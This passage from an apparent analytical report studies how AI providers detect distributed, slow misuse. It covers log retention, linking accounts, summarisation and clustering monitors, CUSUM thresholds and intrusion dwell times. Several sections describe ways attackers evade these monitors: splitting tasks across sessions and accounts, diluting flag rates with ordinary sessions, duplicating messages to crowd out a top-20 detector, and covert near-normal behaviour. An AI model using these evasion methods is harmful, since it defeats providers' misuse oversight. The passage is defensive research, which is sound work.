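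An invented example combines the two effects. Suppose 100 campaigns run on a service that keeps text for 30 days. The provider catches half of them, each on the campaign's last day, and has no earlier flagged content.

| Real length | Campaigns | Caught | Length visible in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 50 | 30 | 3 days |
| 20 days | 30 | 15 | 20 days |
| 120 days | 20 | 5 | 30 days |

The 100 campaigns lasted 31.5 days on average. The 50 that the provider caught lasted 19.8 days on average, but in its log they appear to have lasted 10.8 days. One campaign in five lasted four months, but the provider would report none longer than 30 days. A manager who used that report to choose a retention period would conclude that 30 days was enough, even though the report shows no longer campaigns only because of the 30-day limit.

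The example assumes that the provider catches a smaller share of the long campaigns, which may not be true. If every day of misuse carried a 2% chance of discovery, the provider would catch about 6% of the 3-day campaigns and 91% of the 120-day ones. But an attacker who spreads the same ten requests over more days does not create more evidence, and a detector with a short window cannot link requests that are far apart, so a lower catch rate is more plausible for slow multi-session misuse. The effect of deletion is more certain, because missing early records can only make a campaign look shorter.

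A ban also cuts a campaign short. If a provider stops an attacker after a week, that duration partly reflects how quickly the provider acted, and the attacker may have planned to continue for a year. Several of the longer figures in Anthropic's cases, such as the two weeks for the dating apps and the 20 days for Xiaomi, are periods over which Anthropic counted messages, so the operations may have begun earlier or ended later.

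Deletion matters most for the activist's month-long campaign, because Anthropic keeps ordinary API text for about a month. The campaign may have lasted a month, or it may have started earlier, on days whose text Anthropic had already deleted. Anthropic does not say which.

The same question applies to Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. The search found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with possible harmful uses. Such a search is more likely to find long projects with steady use. A project active every day for a year would turn up in any 30-day search that year, while a three-day project would turn up in about one in eleven. But a project that used Claude on one day each quarter would turn up in only about a third of these searches, and each of those would show just one day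 of work.

Evidence from outside the usage log can sometimes show that a campaign is older than the log suggests. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that had registered their web addresses within ten weeks in mid-2025. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Anthropic's report covers operations it stopped in December 2025 or later, so this campaign was publishing at least eleven weeks before Anthropic stopped it, even if Claude's logs no longer went back that far.

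Most hackers leave no such public trail of dates. For those cases, Anthropic could report both the date of the first activity it found and the date of the oldest record it could still search. If the dates matched, readers would know that the reported length was only a minimum.

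## How are separate sessions and accounts connected?

When people split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, the provider has to work out which records belong together before it can judge them. No provider appears to have published its whole method, but the published details fit a five-step process: the provider scores each exchange, summarises each session, groups the sessions by account, links accounts that the same people seem to run, and judges the group as a whole.

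The two-account version of the payroll case shows why all five steps matter. The user asks the day 1 question from one account and the day 22 question from another.

### From exchanges to accounts

Scoring comes first because it takes little compute. A small classifier can rate every exchange as it arrives, so the provider can reserve slower checks for the few that look odd. Both payroll questions would get low scores, so the later steps would have to detect the misuse in this case.

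*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a system Anthropic built to summarise use of a feature, launched in October 2024, that lets Claude operate a computer. Some misuse of this feature can be detected only by looking at many actions together. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm, which fakes clicks on advertisements for money, and a single click looks the same either way.

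The system first uses a model to condense each exchange, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), into a summary of a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, rates the potential harm, and cites particular exchanges. If a human reviewer agrees that the report points to a violation, the reviewer opens the cited exchanges and a random sample of the others.

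Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. These figures don't measure what share of harmful users the system catches. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on whole users harder to evaluate, though reviewers considered them highly reliable in practice. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions didn't specifically cover them.

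Anthropic restricts access to the summaries as tightly as to the original conversations, and Sumers and colleagues don't give a retention period. If a provider kept summaries after deleting the original conversations, a reviewer couldn't open the exchanges cited in them.

The payroll user had two accounts, so each report contains one ordinary question. If the user had kept to one account, the two summaries could have appeared in the same report, as long as it covered three weeks and the first summary mentioned the security weaknesses.

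### What can link two accounts

Isak and Dressman suggest four things that are harder to spread over many accounts than user names: payment methods, device fingerprints, login tokens and network addresses. A device fingerprint is a combination of details, such as browser version and screen size, that may identify a single machine. A login token is the code that keeps a user signed in. Isak and Dressman did not test any of these, and no AI provider appears to have published how long each stays useful, so the last column of the table is a rough judgement based on how the technology usually works.

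| Signal | What suggests a link | Common false match | How soon it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment method | One card pays for several accounts | Colleagues with a company card | Months or years, but sooner for disposable card numbers |
| Device fingerprint | Several accounts share an unusual set of details | Identical office laptops | Weeks or months, often at a software update |
| Login token | One browser switches between accounts | A shared computer | Hours to weeks, when the token expires |
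| Network address | Several accounts connect from one address | An office, a mobile network or a privacy service | Hours to months, depending on the network |
| Timing | Accounts start, stop or take turns together | Colleagues with the same working hours | When the operator changes the schedule |
| Similar text | Accounts send nearly the same instructions | A popular template | When the operator rewrites the instructions |

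Some of these signals stay reliable longer than others. If the payroll user paid for both accounts with one card, the match on day 22 is as good as it would have been on day 2. A shared network address is much weaker evidence after three weeks, because the internet provider may have given the address to another household. Address records are most useful for comparing accounts that were active at about the same time. An AI provider could make that comparison while the records are fresh, record any link it finds, with the date and the reason, and then delete the addresses.

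API customers leave fewer of these traces. Their requests usually come from a program on a rented server, so there is no browser to fingerprint, and thousands of unrelated customers may use the same cloud company. Connecting their sessions and accounts therefore depends more on payment records, timing and text.

Even a very accurate matching rule makes mistakes when it compares every pair of accounts. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a rule that wrongly matched only one unrelated pair in a billion would still create 500 false links. Errors can also spread from one link to the next. If account A shares a card with account B, and B shares an office network with account C, a system that links accounts on any single match would group all three and attach A's history to C. Requiring two independent signals for each link would prevent many of these mistakes, but it would also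 miss operators whose accounts share only one.

Providers could also make accounts harder to open. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025; first released as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*) suggests stronger identity or payment checks, and cites the rules that require banks to identify their customers. Such checks would make the links between sessions and accounts last longer, but the provider would then hold identity documents as well as conversations.

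### Grouping by meaning

Similar text can connect accounts that share no card, device or address. Shingles like Google Cloud's can find near-copies. Clustering also groups texts that are about the same thing in different words.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this with large samples of conversations. A model writes a short description of each conversation's topic, leaving out private details, and another program turns the description into an embedding. The system then groups the conversations using k-means, a standard method that picks a number of centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A model gives each group a title and sorts the groups into broader categories, so an analyst can start from a few dozen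 headings and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

On 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics were known, Clio identified the right category 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so cost is not a major obstacle to running it often. Anthropic also used it to find a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to produce spam for search engines, and banned the accounts.

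But Clio would miss the payroll user. To protect privacy, it discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or contains too few conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. The two payroll questions would probably also end up in different clusters, since one concerns accounting software and the other remote access. Clio is better suited to finding large, repetitive campaigns, while Anthropic's hierarchical summaries cover one user in depth.

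Clio analyses a batch of past conversations. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that adapts clustering to live traffic. The monitor scores each new request, computes its embedding, and compares it with the centres of the existing clusters. If no centre is close enough, the request starts a new cluster. If a service had stored a million requests in 5,000 clusters, the monitor would make 5,000 comparisons for each new request instead of a million.

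The monitor keeps the most suspicious requests in each cluster, whichever accounts sent them, and drops exact duplicates. It moves to the last step when a cluster has gathered enough moderately suspicious requests or when a new request looks suspicious by itself. A language model then reads the collected requests alongside the new one and decides whether they form a campaign. The procedure adds negligible delay for about 99% of traffic.

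A cluster's centre is an average of embeddings, so a provider could keep it after deleting the conversations. But the model that makes the final judgement needs readable text, so the provider would have to keep at least the suspicious requests. If the day 1 question scored too low to count as suspicious, the monitor would have no text from that day to give the model.

### When one account holds more than one person

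So far the account has been the smallest unit to assemble. Sometimes the provider has to take an account apart first.

When an API key is stolen, the thief's requests are mixed with those of an honest customer. Suppose an insurance company's claims software sends 10,000 requests a day with one key, and a thief adds 50. The thief accounts for about 0.5% of the traffic, so an average suspicion score for the key would barely move, and a summary of the key's use might leave out the thief's requests entirely. The customer may not notice them either. In some of the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic found that the criminals had taken a target's AI keys from its software vendors, so a victim could lose a key without anyone breaking into its own network.

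Metadata from before the theft is the most useful record here because it shows which network addresses, programs, models and hours are normal for the key, so a detector can pick out the requests that don't fit. The logged text then shows what the thief was doing. The customer's engineers can also help by quickly checking whether an unfamiliar address belongs to one of their own servers. Anthropic plans to send signs of stolen credentials directly to customers under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

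A detector can miss a stolen key if these records don't go back far enough. In one of Anthropic's cases, a thief used a key for roughly three weeks. After the first week, a detector that compared each day with the previous seven would be comparing the thief's activity only with the thief's own earlier activity, and the new pattern would start to look normal. With 30 days of history, the detector would still have nine days from before the theft on the 21st day. A provider could get much the same benefit without keeping any text for longer by storing a short profile of how each key was normally used. The profile would become outdated when the customer launched a new product or moved its servers, which for a busy software company might be every few weeks.

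The thief's addresses may change within hours, and the link through the key disappears once the customer cancels the key. To follow the thief to another stolen key, investigators would need something the thief reuses, such as a set of instructions, and recognizing those instructions requires having the text or a fingerprint of it.

A reseller causes the opposite problem, because many strangers appear as one customer. Suppose 1,000 people use an account through a reseller. In a given month, 2% of them ask about weaknesses in payroll software and another 2%, chosen independently, ask about remote-access tools. The account will contain about 20 questions of each kind, but on average only 0.4 people will have asked both, so in most months the suspicious pair comes from different people. A longer detection window makes this worse because it includes more strangers' questions.

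An honest app can solve much of this by sending the safety identifiers described earlier, which are useful as long as each person's identifier stays the same. A reseller that breaks the provider's rules has little reason to send accurate identifiers, so the provider has to tell people apart by what they write. This is fairly easy within one conversation, because a program usually resends the earlier messages with each new one. Across conversations, the provider has only weaker clues, such as language, writing style or a project's name, and the name stops being useful when the project ends.

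Detecting the reseller is easier than identifying its customers. An account that is active at every hour, in many languages and on unrelated subjects is unlikely to belong to one person, and a few days of metadata and topic summaries would probably reveal this pattern. But banning the account removes the provider's best way to link the people who used it, and they may reappear through other accounts the next day.

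### Do detectors with memory work better?

Memory helps even within a single conversation. In 2025 Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a lightweight "sequential" monitor, which rereads the conversation as each message arrives and judges the requests together. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations, including a version of this one, on 582 harmful tasks that Chen's group had split into three to thirteen requests, and on harmless counterparts. Monitors that judged what the AI agent was doing, rather than how the messages were worded, ranked a harmful conversation as more suspicious than a harmless one about 95% of the time. But all the monitors were poor at raising the alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. A late alarm is still useful against slow misuse, because investigators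 can use it to find the rest of the campaign.

Three other studies tested detection across sessions. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues gave a detector the 30 most suspicious queries from a user's history of 10 to 400 queries. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, used 54 artificial scenarios, 26 of them attacks, to compare detectors that read sessions one at a time, the whole log, or a selection of 50 items. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues divided hacking exercises among many AI agents and mixed them into 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations.

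The table lists these alongside Isak and Dressman's test. The false alarm rates can't be compared across rows because the researchers used different denominators.

| Test | Without memory | With memory | False alarms as a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isak and Dressman, checklist | 45% caught, 4% false | 75% caught, 5% false | All alarms |
| Azarafrooz, harder scenarios | 54% caught, 64% false | 73% caught, 21% false | Harmless scenarios built to resemble attacks |
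| Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 10 times background | 75% caught, 2.7% false | 81–87% caught, 2.4–3.1% false | Harmless conversations |
| Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 100 times background | 55% caught, 1.5% false | 66% caught, 1.5% false | Harmless conversations |
| Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues | 90% caught, 84–100% false | 90% caught, 81–87% false | All alarms |

Memory improved the results in every row, though the benefit was small when one query in ten was harmful. When one in 400 was harmful, at a setting that caught 90% of the harmful cases (the last row), memory cut the share of alarms that were false from 99.6% to about 82%. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves human reviewers with many false alarms to review. The paper labels this column a false positive rate, which normally means the share of innocent users flagged, but its values are the share of alarms that were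 wrong.

A low false alarm rate can also mean many errors. One of the mixtures that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues describe has 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones. A false alarm rate of 1.5% there means about 400 wrongly refused conversations, and a real service probably has far more harmless conversations than that mixture.

### More history is not always better

In Azarafrooz's harder scenarios, the detector that read the whole log caught 13 of the 26 attacks, fewer than the 14 caught by reading sessions separately and the 19 caught by reading 50 selected items. Lack of space doesn't explain this, because the log fitted easily into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The whole-log detector caught five attacks that the session-by-session detector missed, but missed six that the other caught, apparently because so much ordinary work surrounded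 them. With only 26 attacks, these differences could be chance, and Azarafrooz, who works at a security company, treats them as a guide to direction only.

Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Hills and colleagues about an AI agent that spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, and only one that tracked suspicious signs as they accumulated detected it. So a provider that extended retention from 30 days to 90 might gain little if it fed the extra text to the same detector.

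Selecting only the most recent queries has a different weakness because older harmful ones drop out as ordinary ones arrive. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found this when they tried a rolling window of a user's latest queries, which had to number fewer than 100 to fit the classifier. For a customer who sends 100 queries a day, that window covers less than a day. Selecting 30 suspicious queries regardless of age avoided this problem. With the larger of two models, it raised the chance of ranking a harmful user above a harmless one from 71% to 86%. The researchers warn that heavy ordinary use can still cause many false alarms.

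Like other compressed histories, a selection of the most suspicious queries can leave out relevant ones. It keeps only 30 of 400 queries, and a plain question about payroll software may not be among them. Adding harmless sessions to a user's history made little difference to Isak and Dressman's checklist, perhaps because it doesn't rank queries against each other. Their top-20 detector was also fairly stable in that test, so a longer history for one user won't necessarily overwhelm a detector that processes only a selection of it.

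Searching across all users is harder. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' monitor kept its advantage when harmless traffic grew from 10 to 100 times the harmful traffic, but it caught fewer campaigns. A longer window could have a similar effect if it added many more harmless conversations than harmful ones. During two months of adversarial testing, the researchers also found that ambiguous requests stayed in the clusters' memory for too long and caused many false alarms. They then removed duplicates and showed the final judge only the most suspicious requests. Expiry dates would also help, and would limit how long the provider needed the text. The checklist probably needs them too.

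That exercise is the largest published test involving many accounts. Six people made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. This happened even when the testers changed IDs, because they reused variations of the same approach. Within one conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off. These results are good evidence that comparing accounts helps detect misuse, at least when the people behind them repeat themselves.

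However, the researchers did not report how detection changed with the number of accounts in a campaign. Isak and Dressman assumed in their tests that each attacker kept one account throughout, as did Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues. Several tests varied the amount of history or harmless traffic, but none varied the number of days between related sessions. A future test could replay the same campaigns with gaps of one, ten and forty days, spread them over one, five and twenty-five accounts, and let network addresses and login tokens expire along the way. If the addresses and tokens never expired, the test would overstate the value of old logs, because in practice the provider might no longer be able to tell whose logs they were.

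## How long a window does the mathematics call for?

Nobody has measured how many days of history a detector needs, but statisticians can estimate it from how much evidence of misuse each session provides, how often sessions occur and how many false alarms the provider will tolerate. For a campaign of two sessions a day, with only faint evidence in each, the estimate is more than five months. A provider that knows in advance what to look for doesn't have to keep the text that long. It can delete the conversations and keep one number for each account, updated after each session.

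### Adding up weak evidence

In sequential testing, an observer weighs evidence as it arrives and stops when it is sufficient, instead of fixing the amount beforehand. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) set out the method for use in factory quality control. It suits any problem in which single events look ordinary and only the total looks wrong. The encyclopaedia article *Sequential probability ratio test* gives the example of Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered his patients. Spiegelhalter and colleagues showed that such a test could have helped identify him well before anyone did.

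Suppose an AI provider's classifier puts a weak flag on 1% of ordinary sessions and 5% of sessions that belong to a campaign. A flag is then five times as likely in a campaign session as in an ordinary one. The natural logarithm of this ratio, called the log-likelihood ratio, measures the evidence from one session. Because it is a logarithm, evidence from separate sessions can be added. A flag adds ln(0.05/0.01), or 1.61. A session with no flag adds ln(0.95/0.99), or about −0.04, because ordinary sessions are slightly more likely to go unflagged.

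On average, an ordinary account's score falls by 0.025 per session and a campaign account's score rises by 0.041. This average rise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which measures how much the detector's results differ between the two kinds of use.

A plain running total works badly when an account changes hands. After two years of honest use, twice a day, the total would be about −36. A thief who then took over the account could run some 875 sessions before the total even got back to zero. E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published a remedy in 1954. His rule, called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), never lets the score fall below zero:

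`S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + l_t)`

Here S_t is the score after session t, and l_t is the evidence from that session. The provider investigates when the score crosses a threshold. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the proofs that no other rule with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay, provided that sessions are independent and the detector's designer knows both flag rates.

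### From evidence to days

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer wait. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives the relation for the standard rule: with a threshold of h, an innocent account goes at least e^h sessions, on average, before a false alarm. To have no more than one false alarm per million sessions, the provider sets h at ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. A campaign climbs towards that threshold by D per session, at r sessions per day. If a is the tolerated rate of false alarms per session, then:

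`days needed ≈ ln(1/a) / (D × r)`

At the flag rates above, detecting the campaign takes 13.8 / 0.041, or about 335 sessions. Over those sessions, the campaign would trigger about 17 flags, while an ordinary account would trigger three or four.

The same formula can give very short delays when each observation is informative. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies it to detecting when a language model starts making things up, and estimates that each token after that point supplies about 3.5 units of evidence, about 85 times as much as a session in the faint campaign. At one false alarm per million tokens, the theoretical minimum delay would be about four tokens.

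| Campaign | Evidence per session | Sessions needed | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of sessions flagged, ten a day | 0.041 | 335 | 33 |
| 5% flagged, two a day | 0.041 | 335 | 167 |
| 5% flagged, two a day over ten unlinked accounts | 0.041 | 335 per account | 1,670 |
| 20% flagged, two a day | 0.43 | 32 | 16 |
| 2% flagged, two a day | 0.004 | 3,530 | 1,765 |
| 5% flagged, two a day, with ordinary flags cut to 0.1% | 0.15 | 93 | 47 |

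A 30-day window holds 60 sessions of the campaign in the second row, which supply about 2.5 of the 13.8 units required. Counting flags also shows that 30 days is too short. In that time the campaign would trigger three flags on average, and an ordinary account 0.6. If the provider investigated every account with three or more flags, it would catch about 58% of such campaigns, along with 2.2% of ordinary accounts, which is more than two million innocent people on a service with a hundred million users.

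The figure of 335 sessions is also only an approximate average. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* includes a correction for the uneven size of the steps, which puts the average here at no more than about 411 sessions. Individual campaigns vary much more than that, because flags happen to come early in some and late in others. By a standard approximation, a provider that wanted to catch nine in ten campaigns would have to follow each for about 540 sessions, or nine months at two sessions a day.

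### What shortens the window

In this example, storing logs for longer helps less than improving the classifier. If the provider tripled its window from 30 days to 90, it would gather 7.4 units, about half of what it needs. A classifier that flagged 20% of campaign sessions instead of 5% would cut the wait to 16 days, well within the logs that providers already keep. Reducing the share of ordinary sessions flagged from 1% to 0.1% would also shorten the wait a great deal, to 47 days, but that is still longer than the 30-day window.

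The effect is so large because evidence shrinks faster than the flag rate does. When a campaign's flag rate is only slightly above the ordinary one, halving the difference makes the wait about four times as long. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) reaches the same conclusion about financial markets, where faint changes take a long time to detect. A provider can't simply choose to have a better classifier, and people who split up a task do so to make each part look ordinary.

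Account linking can matter just as much. The operator with ten accounts uses each one only once every five days, so each account takes about 1,670 days to reach the threshold. The provider needs only one account to cross it, and the first would probably do so after roughly two years. If the provider linked all ten and kept one score for the group, the average wait would be 167 days again. The clustering monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built pools suspicion scores in a similar way, without identifying who owns the accounts.

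But mistaken links can also delay detection. If the provider wrongly attached one equally busy innocent account to the campaign, the clean sessions would lower the shared score, and the average wait for an alarm would grow from 167 days to about 417. With two such accounts attached, the score would tend to fall, and only a chance run of flags would trigger an alarm.

### When a score can replace old text

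The provider needs only the previous score and the newest session to update a CUSUM score. It could classify a session, add the result to the score and delete the text within seconds, and still detect a campaign that had been running for 167 days. But it would have to keep the score for that long, and OpenAI generally keeps classifier outputs for no more than 30 days.

Unlike a tick on a checklist, a flag's effect on the score wears off. About 39 clean sessions cancel one flag, which takes about 20 days at two sessions a day. Time without sessions does not reduce the score, so if an account goes quiet for three months after a flag, the flag still counts when the user returns.

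However, a reviewer cannot tell from the score alone why the alarm went off. When it goes off on day 167, a provider with a 30-day log can read only the last 60 sessions, which contain about three of the 17 flags. One compromise is to keep the text of every session with a weak flag until the score returns to zero. The reviewer would then have most of the flagged sessions that led to the alarm, and the provider would store about 1% of ordinary conversations, most of them for only a few weeks.

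The calculations so far assume that the provider knows what a campaign looks like, including its flag rate. If it knows only that the rate has risen, the textbook method tries every possible rate and starting day, and must recheck past observations each time a new one arrives. In *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022) explain that this search needs a window at least as long as the detection delay. Their alternative estimates the unknown rate from a short recent window and uses that estimate in an ordinary running score. With one unknown rate, their minimum window is about 24 sessions here, or 12 days, compared with the 335 sessions the campaign takes to reach the threshold. Even these windows contain only flags, so the provider could still delete the text.

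A provider could also keep separate scores for separate patterns of misuse, such as fraud, hacking and distillation. Each extra score adds another chance of a false alarm. To keep the total number of false alarms the same with 50 scores, the provider would raise the threshold by ln(50), or about 3.9, and wait only about 95 sessions longer.

None of these scores helps when searching past usage for a new pattern. That still requires the original conversations, or summaries or excerpts that happen to contain the right details.

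The formula also helps little in the payroll case, where all the evidence is in the combination of the two questions. Suppose the pair were a thousand times as common among burglars as among other users. Seeing both questions would then add 6.9 units of evidence, half of what the threshold requires, but only if some record of the first still existed when the second arrived. For slow misuse of this kind, the window needed depends on how long attackers wait between steps, regardless of how many other sessions they have in between.

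### A hundred million users

Even a detector that raises only one false alarm per million sessions would raise about 200 a day on a service with a hundred million users who each have two sessions a day. Weak flags would be far more common. Suppose 1,000 of those users are running a faint campaign, and that each day ordinary sessions trigger about two million weak flags while campaign sessions trigger 100. An investigator who opened a flagged session at random would have about a one in 20,000 chance of finding a campaign.

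When offenders are rare, even a good signal mostly points to innocent people, and overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms are therefore the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance. A provider can't act on every flag, but if it ignores them all, the classifier is useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in company networks and proposes waiting-time policies for responding to signals. A provider that uses a running score also waits before acting, and the score's threshold determines how long.

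| Tolerated false alarms | Threshold | Days to detect the faint campaign | Most false alarms per day, whole service |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per thousand sessions | 6.9 | 84 | 200,000 |
| One per million | 13.8 | 167 | 200 |
| One per hundred million | 18.4 | 223 | 2 |

Because the wait grows only logarithmically as the limit on false alarms tightens, a much stricter limit lengthens it only modestly. Moving from the second row to the third cuts the limit a hundredfold and lengthens the wait by only a third. Moving from the second row to the first halves the wait but could produce more false alarms than investigators can handle. So a provider gains little by tolerating many more false alarms to shorten its window.

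At the middle threshold, the provider would catch about six campaigns a day if new ones kept replacing those it stopped. In the worst case, it would also get 200 false alarms a day, so about 3% of alarms would be correct, still far better than one in 20,000. The limit of 200 is very cautious. If every ordinary user tripped the flag in exactly 1% of sessions, independently each time, a fuller calculation gives about three false alarms a day, and roughly two-thirds of alarms would be correct.

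But ordinary users differ, and this probably matters more than chance. With these settings, the score of anyone who trips the flag in more than 2.5% of sessions will tend to rise. Suppose one user in a thousand works in computer security and trips the flag in 5% of sessions while doing legitimate work. Those 100,000 people would look exactly like the campaign and set off about 600 alarms a day over the first 167 days. Raising the threshold would only delay these alarms.

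Comparing each account's activity with its own past would help here, but an account misused from its first day would have no legitimate activity to compare with. The provider could also compare customers with others in the same line of work, but it would have to rely on what customers say about their jobs, and an attacker can lie.

Published monitors are also much noisier than the one assumed here. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues measured a 1.5% false alarm rate in their harder test, which would mean three million wrong refusals a day at 200 million sessions a day.

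### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that sessions are independent, but real sessions come in runs of related work. A network administrator who spends a week repairing a security hole might trigger nine flags in a row, enough to cross the threshold. If sessions were independent, the chance of that happening to an ordinary user would be one in a billion billion.

Xie, Zou and colleagues describe a generalised rule in which the detector scores each session by how surprising it is given the ones before it. Suppose ordinary users follow one flagged session with another 40% of the time, and campaign users do so 50% of the time. The second flag then scores only 0.22 instead of 1.61. The formula is the same except that a smaller number replaces D, so the wait is longer.

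Behaviour also changes during a campaign. A hacker may spend a month on research, two days on the break-in and another week sorting stolen files, with a different flag rate in each phase. A score tuned to the break-in could miss the research phase, when the victim could still be protected. The provider's tools change too. If the provider replaces its classifier in March, the old and new points may not be comparable, and it can't rescore January's sessions once it has deleted the text. But it could run both classifiers side by side for a few weeks and adjust the new one's points to match the old one's, which requires only recent conversations.

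The hardest assumption to defend is that the attacker ignores the detector. An attacker who added two ordinary sessions for every campaign session would lower the account's flag rate to 2.3%, below the 2.5% at which the score starts to rise, so the score would tend to fall. The provider could tune a second score to this fainter pattern, but that score would need about 2,100 sessions, or nearly a year at six sessions a day.

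Attackers can also exploit how a detector selects what to keep. When Isak and Dressman copied one attack session's messages 25 times, the share of attacks caught by their top-20 detector fell from 59% to 43%, because the copies displaced other messages. With a simple running score, copies would make attacks easier to catch, since each one could add another flag.

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study an attacker who knows how many false alarms the defender will tolerate and stays just close enough to normal behaviour to delay detection. Making the detector a thousand times less prone to false alarms adds a fixed amount to the time needed to catch an ordinary attacker, but it can multiply the time needed to catch this one by about a thousand. The detector then takes roughly as long to catch the attacker as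 to flag an innocent user by mistake, so no practical retention period would be long enough.

Ramtin and colleagues measure the damage done before detection as the delay multiplied by a quantity that grows with the departure from normal behaviour, so an attacker who stays this close to normal does less harm per session. This gives some protection against distillation or mass propaganda, which need volume, but much less in the payroll case, where the attacker needs only two answers.

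## What has intrusion detection learned about how far back to look?

Security specialists generally advise organisations to keep network logs for about a year. Victims now notice about half of intrusions within two weeks, but spies can stay hidden for more than a year. An AI provider can use these figures to estimate how long after an intrusion a victim will ask for help. The one-year advice is a weaker guide to how long to keep AI logs, because network logs mostly record logins and connections, while AI logs contain what people wrote.

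### How long intruders go unnoticed

The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates computer break-ins for the affected organisations. Its annual M-Trends report gives the median dwell time, the number of days from first compromise to discovery that half of cases exceed.

The table's medians up to 2015 come from RSA Conference, eWeek's *Breach Detection Time Is Dropping, FireEye Finds* (2015) and SecurityWeek. Those for 2019 to 2022 come from CISO MAG, RSA Conference and ITWeb's *Global median dwell time declines to just over two weeks* (2023). The 2023 and 2024 figures come from *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025), and the 2025 figure comes from CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026).

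| Year | Median days, all cases | Victim found it | Outsider reported it | Attacker announced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | | | |
| 2012 | 243 | | | |
| 2013 | 229 | | | |
| 2014 | 205 | | | |
| 2015 | 146 | | | |
| 2019 | 56 | | | |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | |
| 2021 | 21 | | | |
| 2022 | 16 | | | |
| 2023 | 10 | | | |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 26 | 5 |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | |

When an attacker announces a break-in, the dwell time depends more on the attacker's schedule than on the victim's alertness. A ransomware gang, for example, has to reveal itself to get paid for unlocking a company's files. In 2024 the median dwell time was 5 days for intrusions that attackers announced and 10 days for those that victims found themselves. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), victims first learned of the intrusion from the attacker in 14% of all cases in 2025 and in 44% of ransomware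 cases.

More ransomware can therefore lower the median without anyone finding spies sooner. Suppose an investigation firm handles 60 espionage cases of 200 days each and 40 ransomware cases of 5 days each. The median is 200 days. The next year, the firm again handles 60 espionage cases of 200 days each, but the number of 5-day ransomware cases rises to 100. The median drops to 5 days. A similar shift probably explains part of the real decline. When the median fell from 56 days to 24 in 2020, Mandiant credited better detection but also the surge in ransomware and other extortion, as CISO MAG reported.

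The mix of attackers moved the other way in 2025, when espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups Mandiant observed and financially motivated ones fell from 55% to 41%. The overall median dwell time rose by three days, even though the medians for cases found by victims and by outsiders each fell by a day. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases involving North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs, often under false identities.

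The longest intrusions last far longer than any of these medians. *The Blue Team Myth* (2015), a post on a computer forensics blog, points out that the longest intrusion in Mandiant's data for 2014 lasted 2,982 days, or more than eight years, while the median was 205 days. The post also cites a report from the same year by another security firm, Trustwave, which gives a median of 86 days. The two firms had different clients and may have counted differently, so neither median describes break-ins in general.

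These statistics include only intruders who have been discovered. Someone who broke into a network in 2023 and is still there undetected will count towards the median dwell time only in the year of discovery, so the newest median always leaves out the slowest intruders now at work.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes attackers as splitting into fast criminals and patient spies. Criminals who break in often hand their access to a second group, which carries out the main attack. The median time between break-in and handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A year of logs might help an investigator afterwards, but stopping these criminals depends on how quickly someone reads the newest alerts.

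### When the logs ran out

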